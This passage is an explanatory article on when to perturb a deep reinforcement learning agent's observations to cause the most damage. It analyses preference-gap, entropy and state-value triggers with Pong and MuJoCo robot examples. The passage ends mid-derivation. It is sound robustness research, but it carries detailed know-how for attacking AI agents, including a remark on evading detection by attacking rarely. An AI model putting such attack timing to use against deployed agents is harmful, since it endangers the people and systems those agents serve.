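# When to attack a deep reinforcement learning policy: action-preference and value-based timing rules

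## Background: agents, perturbed observations and the choice of moment

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions one after another to collect as much reward as possible. These networks play video games, control simulated robots and drive simulated cars. As with image classifiers, a small, carefully chosen change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, can change the network's output. This makes a classifier give a wrong label, while it makes an agent take a wrong action that affects everything the agent encounters afterwards.

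An agent may take a thousand actions in one game, and a wrong one does far more harm at some moments than at others. An attacker who can corrupt the agent's input must therefore choose when to do it as well as how. The simplest timing rules compare one number with a threshold at every step. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed attacking when the agent's network puts much more probability on its most likely action than on its least likely one. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, proposed attacking when the network's estimate of future reward is high.

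### Pong as a running example

In the Atari game Pong, the player's paddle guards the right edge of the screen and a computer-controlled paddle guards the left. The player wins a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when it gets past the player's paddle. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, which documents the game as a test environment for learning agents, specifies a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels as the observation and lists six actions. Kos and Song checked each action by hand and found only three distinct effects: moving up, moving down and staying put.

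*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard terms, which apply readily to Pong. The state s is the full situation of the game, meaning where the ball and paddles are and how they are moving. The observation is what the agent receives, here the image. Papers on attacks often write s for both, but the distinction matters once an attacker makes the two differ. The policy π assigns each action a a probability π(a|s) in state s. The return is the total reward over an episode, which in Pong is points won minus points lost in one game. Many definitions multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

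Three further quantities describe how good a situation or an action is. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows its policy after that. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An invented example shows why these quantities matter for timing. Suppose the ball is about to reach the paddle and only an upward move will meet it. The policy gives "up" a probability of 0.90 and the other two moves 0.05 each, and the Q-values are 1.0 for "up", −0.6 for "stay" and −1.0 for "down". The state value is then 0.90 × 1.0 + 0.05 × (−0.6) + 0.05 × (−1.0) = 0.82, and the advantage of "down" is −1.82. An attacker who forces "down" at this step only therefore lowers the agent's expected return by 1.82. If the ball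 is instead at the far side of the screen, the Q-values might be 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, with the policy choosing among the moves almost evenly. Forcing "down" there lowers the expected return by about 0.01.

An attacker has only a network's estimates of these true values, and what the network estimates depends on its training. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest. A3C, the other common algorithm in this literature, trains an actor, which outputs action probabilities, and a critic, which estimates V(s). A timing rule that uses any of these outputs is affected by their errors.

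### How a perturbation changes an action

The victim is the trained agent under attack, and its policy stays fixed throughout. A perturbation is a small change that the attacker adds to what the victim observes. In a game with a ball and paddles, for example, it changes the image the victim receives but not the actual positions of the ball and paddles. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, lists perturbing observations among the most extensively studied attacks on such agents.

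Small changes to an observation can change the victim's action because the network has so many inputs. Atari networks commonly receive the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a weighted sum of n inputs and shifts each input by up to ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then grows by up to ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With ε = 0.001 and n = 28,224, it can grow by about 28 times m, although no pixel moves by more than a thousandth of its range. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for small shifts to add up in the same way. If the combined shift raises the score of "down" above that of "up", the victim moves down.

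An attacker can try to cause any change of action or a particular one. An untargeted perturbation only pushes the output away from the action the victim would have taken. In Pong that may achieve very little, since the victim may switch from one "up" action to its duplicate, or stay put when staying is nearly as good. A targeted perturbation aims at a chosen action, and Lin and colleagues chose the one the policy ranks lowest, reasoning that it should reduce reward the most. Other work uses these labels differently. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) classifies the timed attack of Lin and colleagues as "untargeted", a word it uses for attacks that do not aim at the worst case for the episode as a whole.

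Two methods of computing perturbations come up repeatedly. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts every input by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of a loss function. The Carlini-Wagner method, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), uses repeated optimisation to search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the Carlini-Wagner method as generally more powerful than the fast gradient sign method, but says it requires more computation. An attacker who uses it therefore has more to gain from skipping time steps.

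### The every-step attack

The first attacks on trained agents had no timing rule. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) perturbed every observation. This is called the uniform attack in later literature and the every-step attack here. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three learning algorithms, kept up to three of the best policies for each combination, and averaged the undiscounted return over ten episodes. Fast gradient sign perturbations of ε = 0.001 reduced the return by half or more in many cases.

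A change of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness level of an ordinary 8-bit image, which is about 0.004 on the same scale, so rounding the perturbed image to 8 bits restores the original. This makes the networks' sensitivity more striking but the attack less of a threat, because the attacker would have to alter the network's input after the image has been converted to real numbers.

Lin and colleagues called the every-step attack preliminary, arguing that it treats each frame as a separate classification problem even though the frames follow from one another and rewards are rare. In their Pong example, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball is coming down near the paddle, changes the victim's action from "up" to "down" and makes it miss the ball. The same kind of perturbation at step 25, when the ball is far away, has no effect on the reward.

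### What the attacker can read

Most of the timing rules assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and parameters and can run the network at will. Huang and colleagues tested black-box attackers, who lacked this access. They knew the game but had to compute perturbations on a policy they had trained themselves. Their attacks did less damage than white-box attacks, and even less when they did not know the victim's training algorithm, but still cut the return significantly in most games.

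An attacker needs less access to decide when to attack a policy than to decide how. The rule of Lin and colleagues requires only the victim's action probabilities, which an attacker might read from the network's outputs without knowing its weights. For a DQN, the rule uses Q-values instead. The rule of Kos and Song requires V(s), which can be harder to get because an A3C agent uses its critic during training but does not need it to act, so a deployed system may not contain one. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) has recordings of the task but no access to the victim's parameters, gradients or critic. Such an attacker could apply a threshold rule only to a substitute network, and would have to assume that the same moments matter for both networks.

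It is natural to assume white-box access when someone is testing the robustness of their own agent, since they already have the network, but this is a strong assumption to make about a criminal.

### The timing problem

Lin and colleagues wrote the choice of moments as an optimisation problem. An episode has L steps. At each step t a binary variable b_t says whether the attacker acts (1) or not (0), and δ_t is the perturbation the attacker would apply. The victim receives s̄_t in place of s_t, and the attacker solves:

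minimise R(s̄_1, …, s̄_L) over all b_t and δ_t

subject to s̄_t = s_t + b_t δ_t, b_t ∈ {0, 1}, and Σ b_t ≤ Γ

Here R is the victim's expected return from the first step, and Γ is the largest number of attacks allowed, which Lin and colleagues take to be far smaller than L. The attack rate is the number of attacks divided by L. Setting Γ = L permits the every-step attack. The limit on the size of δ_t comes from the method that computes the perturbation, not from this formula.

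At each step the attacker either attacks or doesn't, so an episode of L steps has 2^L possible schedules. For 100 steps that is about 10^30, and capping the number of attacks at 25 still leaves more than 10^23. Real episodes are longer. Kos and Song perturbed every tenth frame of Pong, or about 125 frames per episode, which implies episodes of about 1,250 frames. The number of possible schedules is then 2^1250, which has 377 digits.

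The number of possible schedules matters because an attacker cannot score each step separately and take the best Γ of them. An attack at step 30 changes the action, which changes the state at step 31, and the state the attacker planned to exploit at step 40 may never arise. The attacker therefore cannot work out a schedule's value from a recording of an unattacked game. The attacker has to play the schedule out, and more than once if the game has randomness in it, as in the current version of the Farama Foundation environment, which repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. Attacks also interact. If one perturbation has already put the ball out of the victim's reach, a second does no further harm. In other positions a single wrong move does no harm because the victim corrects it at the next step, and only two or three in a row lose the point. The problem also mixes yes-or-no variables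 with continuous ones, and problems of this class are hard to solve in general.

The exponential count does not by itself make an optimal attack intractable. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that attacking a fixed victim is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with manipulations as actions and damage as reward. An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy, and who decides at each state as it is reached, can compute an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and policy. They limit what each manipulation may look like, whereas Lin and colleagues limit the number of manipulations. That cap could be added by including the number of attacks left in the state, which would multiply the number of states by Γ + 1. The computation is still infeasible in Pong, because its time grows with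 the number of possible screens, which is too large. The attacker can still learn a good attack by trial and error, but this requires playing episodes against the victim.

Threshold rules need no model of the game, practice episodes or search. Lin and colleagues split the problem in two, choosing when to attack (the b_t) with one heuristic and how to perturb the observation (the δ_t) with another. At each step, the attacker runs the current observation through the victim's network, computes a number from the output and attacks if that number reaches a threshold β. Lin and colleagues use the preference gap c(s), which is the highest action probability minus the lowest. The timing decision takes about one forward pass, meaning one evaluation of the network. The attacker needs this extra pass because the rule uses the clean image, while the victim's own pass will run on the perturbed one.

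The procedure no longer includes the cap Γ. Although β influences how many attacks occur, the attacker learns the number only by running episodes. A rule based on one state at a time also cannot plan two attacks that work only together. *STA* (2026), which attacks driving agents, still faults earlier methods for perturbing each time step independently and largely ignoring long-term dependence.

### Why testers limit the number of attacks

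Qiaoben and colleagues observe that timed attacks aim to be less frequent, not more powerful. Perturbing every observation is therefore a reasonable way to test how badly an agent can fail, although it is not always the most harmful. In their small grid world, the routes to the best and worst outcomes pass through the same square and leave it by the same move. An untargeted attack that must act at every step disrupts that move too, and so steers the victim away from the worst outcome. An attacker free to skip that square would do more harm.

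The more common reason for attacking only some frames is that the attacker has limited resources. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) include sparse attacks in *ARB4WM*, a robustness benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, because a real adversary may lack the computation, bandwidth or sensor access to corrupt every frame. They also want to find the lowest attack frequency that destabilises an agent. Attacking every second frame still did substantial damage to their agents, while attacking every fourth had an effect close to that of random noise.

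Lin and colleagues also argue that an attacker who perturbs every observation is more likely to be detected. This is plausible, but they ran no detector, so their experiments measure how rarely one can attack, not how well attacking rarely avoids detection. A monitor that compares successive frames might even detect an isolated perturbation more easily than a constant one.

The list of steps that a sparse attack picks may be its most useful product for anyone trying to understand or repair an agent. If perturbing every step ruins a game of Pong, the tester learns that the agent is fragile somewhere. If perturbing a quarter of the steps does the same damage, as Lin and colleagues found on average across their games, the tester has a much shorter list of decisions on which the return could depend, and can look at what the ball was doing at each of them.

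## What the preference gap measures

Lin and colleagues define the preference gap in state s as:

c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s)

The attacker acts when c(s) ≥ β. The gap is 0 when the policy gives every action the same probability, and 1 when it always takes the same action. Lin and colleagues reason that a well-trained agent spreads its probability evenly only when all actions are equally good, and strongly prefers one action only when others would lose reward. They therefore use the agent's confidence to measure how much the choice of action affects reward. How well this works depends on how the agent was trained.

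### Versions for Q-networks, and entropy

For a DQN, Lin and colleagues first convert the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/T)

The preference gap is then the highest p minus the lowest. A low temperature T exaggerates differences between Q-values, and a high one shrinks them. T is a setting of the attacker's rule that the attacker has to choose along with β, and it has no effect on what the victim does.

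An attacker could also skip the conversion and apply a threshold to the value gap, max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), which is in units of reward.

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, use all the probabilities instead of the two extremes. Their measure is the Shannon entropy of the action distribution, divided by its largest possible value:

ζ(s) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) / log m

Here m is the number of actions. The entropy is 1 for an even distribution and falls towards 0 as the policy becomes certain, so the attacker acts when the entropy is below a threshold. For a DQN, the method also applies a softmax first. In Pong, the entropy was low when the ball was close to the paddle and near 1 when it was far away.

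*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) describes methods that instead attack when the variance of the Q-values is low, to be stealthy. A strange move presumably attracts less attention when the choice of move matters little, but for the same reason it does little damage.

### Two positions in Pong

Invented Q-values for two positions in Pong, which has three distinct moves, show how the measures compare at T = 1. In the first position, the ball is near the paddle. "Up" is the right move (1.0), the victim can still recover from staying put (0.2), and "down" loses the point (−1.0). In the second, the ball is far away and the Q-values for the same moves are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99.

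For the near ball, the exponentials of the Q-values are 2.718, 1.221 and 0.368, which sum to 4.308. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.631, 0.284 and 0.085, so the preference gap is 0.546. For the far ball, the probabilities are 0.334, 0.334 and 0.331.

| Measure | Ball near | Ball far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value gap (best minus worst Q-value) | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| Best minus second-best Q-value | 0.8 | 0 |
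| Best minus average Q-value | 0.93 | 0.003 |
| Preference gap c at T = 1 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| Normalised entropy at T = 1 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Every measure separates the two positions, so a suitable threshold on any of them would make the attacker act when the ball is near and wait when it is far. The near-ball entropy of 0.78 is fairly high for a position in which one move loses the point, and an attacker who assumed that "low entropy" meant below 0.5 would not attack there.

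With two actions, entropy and the preference gap rank states in the same order, because both depend only on the larger probability. A β of 0.3 corresponds to an entropy threshold of about 0.93. With three actions, the rankings can differ. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 give a preference gap of 0.55 and an entropy of 0.75, while probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 0.50 and 0.63. The state with one favourite action is the better target by preference gap, but the state with two equal favourites is the better target by entropy.

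Which ranking is more useful depends on the perturbation. An attacker who can force the least likely action may do well in either state. In the state with two favourites, an untargeted perturbation may only swap one good action for the other, which does the victim no harm. Qu and colleagues combine entropy with an untargeted attack whose search stops as soon as any other action overtakes the original one. The difference between the best and second-best Q-values would suit that attack better, since a victim that always takes its best action loses at least that much value when it is made to switch.

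### What β means in units of reward

For two actions, there is an exact formula linking the preference gap to the value gap. Write g for the value gap. The softmax gives the better action a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)) and the other action the rest, so:

c = (1 − e^(−g/T)) / (1 + e^(−g/T)) = tanh(g/2T)

The last step multiplies top and bottom by e^(g/2T). Solving for g gives the value gap at which the attacker starts to act:

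g = T × ln((1 + β)/(1 − β))

With two actions and T = 1, a threshold of β = 0.3 requires a value gap of about 0.62, β = 0.5 requires 1.10, and β = 0.9 requires 2.94. In Pong, a move that decides a single point has a value gap of at most 2, the difference between winning the point (+1) and losing it (−1). For such a move, c never exceeds 0.76, so an attacker who set β = 0.9 would never attack when only one point was at stake.

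A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing T. In the three-move example, the preference gap c for the near ball is almost 1 at T = 0.1 but only 0.07 at T = 10. At T = 0.005, c is 0.40 even for the far ball, so β = 0.3 would trigger an attack over a difference of one hundredth of a point.

Rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing T, because the softmax depends only on Q/T. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), which tests whether an agent shares a person's goals, similarly objects to comparing Q-value gaps between agents. Infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy, so the gaps can be arbitrarily large without changing behaviour. A threshold tuned on one game or agent may therefore not suit another.

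With more than two actions, c also depends on the actions in between. A value gap of 2.0 among three actions at T = 1 gives c = 0.68 if the middle action is as bad as the worst, and 0.40 if it is as good as the best. Duplicate actions like those in Pong have a stronger effect. Suppose each move has two copies with equal Q-values. The softmax then splits each probability in half, and c for the near ball falls from 0.55 to 0.27, below a threshold of 0.3, even though the stakes are the same. If k actions tie for best, c cannot exceed 1/k at any temperature, but the tie does not affect the value gap.

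### Where the measure came from

The idea that some decisions matter more than others predates these attacks. Lin and colleagues credit it to Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), which sought to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still poor. For a state with two actions, Farahmand defined the action gap as |Q*(x,1) − Q*(x,2)|, where Q* is the value under the best possible policy. If each estimate is off by less than half the gap, the agent still picks the right action. If the gap is tiny, the agent may pick the wrong action, but it loses very little. In a test problem with 500 states, the performance loss shrank at nearly twice the exponential rate of the value error.

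Ordinary estimation errors therefore tend to change decisions where a wrong action loses little return, while an attacker wants to change them where it loses a lot. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the same pattern, in which a large gap makes a wrong choice more harmful but also less likely. The states where an attacker has the most to gain may also be the hardest in which to change the action.

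For more than two actions, later work usually defines the action gap as the best value minus the second best. The difference between the best and the worst appears in research on teaching. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained agent teach a beginner by suggesting actions, but only a limited number of times. They measured the importance of a state as:

I(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a)

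The teacher gives advice when I(s) reaches a threshold t and it still has advice left. The value-gap attack uses the same kind of threshold for the opposite purpose, to force the worst action rather than recommend the best, but it doesn't track how many attacks remain. An attacker could easily add such a counter, but would then use the whole budget on the first steps that qualified, even if better ones came later.

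Torrey and Taylor took the formula from Clouse, who used it in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (1996) to estimate a learner's confidence. They argued that when the formula is applied to a fully trained teacher, the result is a better guide to how much a state matters. In their version of Pac-Man, importance peaked periodically, which fits a game where some moves lose the game and most matter little. Importance also varied in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill and no single move decides the outcome.

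The measure may be better suited to attacking than to teaching. A teacher wastes advice whenever the student already intended to make the right move. An attacker rarely has this problem with a well-trained victim, because the victim would almost never choose its worst action on its own.

Researchers have also used such measures to find decisions that a person should inspect before trusting an agent. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) tried both policy entropy and Q-values and found Q-values more reliable. A policy can learn to exploit features of its environment to raise its entropy while its behaviour barely varies. For example, if the environment clips large actions to a maximum, the policy can spread its probability over many actions that have the same effect, much like Pong's duplicate moves. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*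 (2024) describes the Q-value measure in that work as the best action's value minus the average. For a victim that always takes its best action, this is the value lost when an attacker makes it pick one at random.

### What one forced action costs

Suppose the attacker forces action a in state s and then leaves the victim alone. The expected return falls from V(s) to Q(s,a), so the attack costs:

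V(s) − Q(s,a)

Forcing action a in state s causes an expected loss in return of V(s) − Q(s,a), which is the advantage with its sign reversed. V(s) is the average of the Q-values weighted by the victim's action probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest Q-value, and Q(s,a) cannot be less than the lowest. The loss is therefore at most the value gap, the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. It equals the value gap when the victim is greedy (always takes the action with the highest Q-value) and the attacker forces the action with the lowest.

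In the near-ball position, forcing "down" on a greedy victim lowers its expected return by 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0, the whole value gap. If the victim had the same Q-values but chose its moves with probabilities 0.631, 0.284 and 0.085, V(s) would be 0.60 and the same attack would lower its expected return by 1.60. Such a victim already plays "down" about one time in twelve, and the attack changes nothing on those occasions. Forcing "stay" would lower this victim's expected return by only 0.40.

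For a single attack on a DQN with accurate Q-values, the value gap is therefore the best state-by-state measure to maximise, because it equals the harm the attack causes. If the return is discounted from the start of the episode, the attacker should also multiply the gap by γ^t. The preference gap is an increasing function of the value gap when there are two actions, and a rough guide to it when there are more.

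### Several attacks in one episode

*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) criticises the action gap because it measures the value lost by departing from the best action just once, not the difference in value between two policies. This criticism does not apply when the attacker strikes once, but it does when the attacker strikes repeatedly, because repeated attacks effectively replace the victim's policy with a worse one.

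Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference in value between any two policies, now called the performance difference lemma. Let π be the victim's normal policy and π̃ the policy it follows in effect under attack. The two agree at every step the attacker leaves alone. Then:

V^π(s_0) − V^π̃(s_0) = Σ_t γ^t E[V^π(s_t) − Q^π(s_t, a_t)]

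The left side is the return loss. On the right, the states s_t and actions a_t come from the attacked episode, while V^π and Q^π are the normal policy's value functions. Kakade and Langford multiply all their values by 1 − γ, so their formula looks slightly different; the course note *Performance Difference Lemma* derives the version without this factor.

The proof compares one step at a time. Under attack, the victim's expected return is the first reward plus γ times V^π̃(s_1). If the attacker stopped after the first step, it would be the same reward plus γ times V^π(s_1), which is Q^π(s_0, a_0) on average. So the loss splits into two parts:

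V^π(s_0) − V^π̃(s_0) = E[V^π(s_0) − Q^π(s_0, a_0)] + γ E[V^π(s_1) − V^π̃(s_1)]

The last term is the original difference, one step later. Splitting it repeatedly in the same way produces the sum. At steps without an attack, the victim chooses its usual actions, whose advantages average to zero, so only the attacked steps contribute.

The total loss from the attacks is a discounted sum of one-step losses, each at most the value gap in that state. These states come from the attacked episode, so value gaps recorded in a normal game can misstate the damage. Suppose the value gap is 2.0 at each of five consecutive steps while the ball approaches, because a wrong move at any of them loses the point. The recorded gaps add up to 10, but attacking all five steps can lose only that one point. Once the first attack has lost it, the gaps at the remaining four steps fall to about zero.

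The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a state has a value gap of 0.3, and the victim can normally recover from one wrong move there, but a second wrong move immediately afterwards would reduce its expected return by a further 1.7. An attacker that requires a gap of 0.6 skips the first state and never reaches the state where the second attack would happen. Together, the two attacks would have reduced the victim's expected return by 2.0, ignoring discounting.

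The value-gap rule is therefore sound for a single step, but it does not account for what happens after the attack. Li and colleagues criticise threshold rules for this and instead train a second agent to choose when to attack.

Farahmand's proof contains the same sum and gives another reason for caution. To bound the total loss, Farahmand used a coefficient that measures how much more often the flawed policy visits each state than the best policy does. If the flawed policy reaches states that the best policy never visits, the coefficient can be infinite, and the bound then places no limit on the loss. A successful attack can easily cause this by taking the victim into situations it rarely met in training. The victim's Q-values are likely to be least accurate there, and the attacker must use them to choose the next attack.

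### When a policy's probabilities reflect the stakes

This applies most directly to a DQN, whose outputs are meant to estimate action values. An A3C agent instead outputs action probabilities learned by policy gradient, which adjusts the network to increase expected return. Whether those probabilities reflect the actions' values depends on a detail of the training.

Many such algorithms add a bonus for entropy, so that the agent keeps exploring instead of settling on one action. O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, worked out what policy this leads to when training has converged. If the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, then:

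π(a|s) = exp(A(s,a)/α − H(s))

Here α is the weight on the entropy bonus and H(s) is the entropy of the policy in state s. This is a softmax with α as the temperature, so differences in probability reflect differences in value. A neural network shares its parameters across states and satisfies the formula only approximately. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar formula for the policy that maximises reward plus entropy over the whole episode, and *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) restates the result for a more general penalty on departing from a default policy. In these versions, the Q-values include future entropy bonuses or penalties as well as reward.

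For such an agent, an attacker can recover the value gap from the probabilities alone. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes H(s), which leaves:

max Q − min Q = α × ln(max π / min π)

In the near-ball example with α = 1, this gives ln(0.631/0.085), or 2.0, which is the correct value. If the theory holds, the logarithm of the ratio is a better measure than the preference gap, because it gives the right answer for any number of actions and is not affected by duplicates. However, it depends heavily on the smallest probability, which a network may estimate badly. If that probability is 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the logarithm changes by 2.3, while the preference gap hardly changes.

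The size of the penalty α also matters, and O'Donoghue and colleagues say it is usually small. With two actions and α = 0.01, a preference gap of 0.3 corresponds to a value gap of 0.006, and a preference gap of 0.9 to a value gap of 0.03. If rewards are on the scale of Pong points, both value gaps are trivial, so moving β from 0.3 to 0.9 only changes which trivial decisions exceed the threshold. Every decision that matters has a preference gap very close to 1, but so do many decisions that don't matter.

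Without an entropy bonus, the preference gap no longer reflects the size of the value gap. Mei and colleagues study policy gradient with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each state and action, and they show that the probability of the best action tends to 1 however small its advantage in value. After enough training, a state with a value gap of 0.01 has nearly the same preference gap as one with a value gap of 2.0. A fully deterministic policy has c equal to 1 and entropy equal to 0 in every state, so an attacker using either rule attacks at every step.

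Before training reaches that point, the probabilities depend on its history. The gradient for an action is proportional to its advantage, its current probability and how often the agent visits the state. Mei and colleagues show how much the starting point can matter, using three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities and kept the rewards the same, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

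Such a policy can have a strong preference in a trivial situation it has met thousands of times and almost none in a vital situation it has rarely met. This repetition may help explain strong preferences on harmless steps in a driving simulator. A3C normally includes an entropy bonus, which gives the rule of Lin and colleagues some theoretical support for A3C agents. Whether that support extends to other policy-gradient agents depends on how they were trained.

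### What the attacker has to assume

Even with a DQN, the value gap equals the harm only if the Q-values are accurate for both the best and the worst action. A trained agent seldom takes its worst action, so it has little recent experience of what follows. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) define the worst action as the one with the lowest Q-value and explicitly assume that training has brought the Q-values close to optimal. Q-values converge to optimal in the limit when Q-learning uses a table, but they note that nobody had proved this in general for neural networks.

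Errors in the Q-values also tend to inflate the value gap, because the maximum favors overestimates and the minimum favors underestimates. If each Q-value in the far-ball position is off by up to 0.1, a true gap of 0.01 can appear as 0.21. The softmax limits the effect of underestimating an action that already has a low probability, because that probability cannot fall much further. If the network wrongly gives "down" a value of −3.0 instead of −1.0 in the near-ball position, the value gap doubles to 4.0 but c rises only from 0.55 to 0.67.

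Some networks are deliberately trained to output values that differ from the true ones. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) proposes learning rules that widen the difference between the best action and the others while leaving the best policy unchanged, because this makes the agent's choices more reliable. If read as true values, such an agent's Q-values would overstate how much a wrong move reduces its return.

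The attacker must also assume that the perturbation works. If forcing "down" would reduce the victim's return by 2.0 but succeeds only a quarter of the time, and otherwise changes nothing, the expected loss is 0.5, so a state with a value gap of 1.0 and a reliable perturbation is a better target. The threshold rules ignore the chance of failure, although the attacker could test the perturbed image on the victim's network before deciding whether to attack. This test matters most in states with large gaps, where the perturbation has to overcome a larger difference between the network's outputs.

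Finally, Q(s,a) assumes that the victim acts normally after the forced action. This holds for an isolated attack, but not when the ball's approach keeps the preference gap above β for several frames in a row and the attacker attacks in every one.

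## What triggers based on the state value measure

A state-value trigger uses only V(s), the victim's expected return, and ignores the individual actions. It has two opposite versions. Kos and Song attack when V(s) is above a threshold, because the victim is then close to a reward. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) attack when V(s) is below a threshold, because a robot with a low expected return may be about to fall. Each version makes sense for its intended task, but V(s) doesn't measure how much the next action matters, which is what the attacker needs to know.

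### High values and approaching rewards

Kos and Song attacked an A3C agent playing Pong, perturbing a frame only when the critic's value estimate for the clean frame exceeded 1.4. This did more damage than perturbing every tenth frame. Schott and colleagues describe the rule as focusing on high-reward moments.

The rule suits tasks with rare rewards that come at distinct moments, because discounting makes V(s) rise as the next reward approaches. If a victim wins a point every 60 steps and γ is 0.99, V(s) is 2.21 at the step that brings the point, drops to 1.22 immediately afterwards, and climbs back to 2.21 by the next point.

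However, the decisive action comes some time before the reward. Suppose the victim wins each point with a stroke 20 steps earlier, when V(s) is 1.81. With a threshold of 1.5, the attacker perturbs the last 39 steps before each point. These include the stroke, but also the 20 steps after it, when the ball is on its way past the opponent and the victim can no longer change the result. Raising the threshold to 2.0 should restrict the attack to the most important moments, but the attacker then perturbs only the last ten steps and misses the decisive stroke.

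This victim is certain to win every point. For a victim that sometimes loses, V(s) also rises when winning the point becomes certain, which again happens after the stroke.

### Low values and falling robots

Xiong and colleagues worked with simulated walking and running robots that receive reward at every step, mostly for moving forward. In most of the tasks, the episode ends if the robot falls, so a low V(s) is a warning sign. If a robot receives a reward of 3 per step and γ is 0.99, V(s) is about 300 while it runs steadily, but only about 29 if it is certain to fall after ten more steps. Xiong and colleagues say a low value may mean that the robot's situation is precarious or that the policy performs badly from that state, and they count both as vulnerability.

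The weakness of this reasoning is that V(s) already takes the victim's own next action into account. A robot that stumbles but reliably catches itself still has a V(s) near 300, even though a wrong action at that moment would cost it about 270. The robot with a V(s) of 29 is going to fall anyway. When rewards are never negative, no Q-value can be below zero, so the cost of one forced action has a simple upper limit:

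V(s) − Q(s,a) ≤ V(s)

A low-value rule therefore picks the states where the victim has the least expected reward left to lose. For these robots, state value is only an approximate limit on that loss, because the tasks also penalize effort and returns can be negative. One of the four-legged Ant victims finished with a return of −893 under attack.

A better argument for the rule is that small perturbations may work more often in low-value states. In continuous control, a perturbation often shifts the action slightly instead of replacing it with the worst one. A steady robot can absorb that shift, but one that is already off balance may not. The best targets would then be states between steady and hopeless, such as one with a V(s) of 150, where the robot in this example has about a 45% chance of recovering. A threshold just above 150 would include these states, but it would also include every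 hopeless one.

A successful attack lowers V(s), which affects the two versions differently. The low-value rule keeps triggering, which helps if it takes several wrong actions in a row to make a robot fall. The high-value rule stops triggering once V(s) drops below the threshold. This reduces the number of perturbations in Pong, where the victim can lose a point only once.

### What Xiong and colleagues tested

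Their experiments used five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. Observations contain 11 to 376 numbers, and actions contain 3 to 17. For each robot, they attacked one victim trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and one trained with TD3. PPO trains a critic that estimates V, which they used directly. TD3 trains a Q-function and a policy π that outputs one action per observation o, so they computed V(o) as Q(o, π(o)).

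They combined the trigger with four ways of computing perturbations, and most of the attacks were severe. The TD3 Humanoid's return fell from about 5,500 to between 420 and 585. The result for the PPO Walker2d depended heavily on the perturbation method. Its return was about 4,000 without attack, 3,510 when they chose perturbations to minimise a learned Q-function, and −38 when they trained the attacker by reinforcement learning.

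It is unclear how much the timing contributed. According to their appendix, Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold using a simple search for the lowest attack frequency that still reduced performance as much as an earlier learned attack had. But they report no thresholds or attack rates and do not compare the trigger with an every-step attack. A high enough threshold makes the attacker act at every step, and the published returns would be compatible with an attack rate close to that. The omission is understandable because the paper is about a defence, and the trigger only had to produce attacks worth defending against. However, this means there is very little direct evidence for the low-value rule beyond its rationale.

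### Why neither level implies high stakes

Suppose every Q-value in a state increases by the same constant k:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + k for every action a

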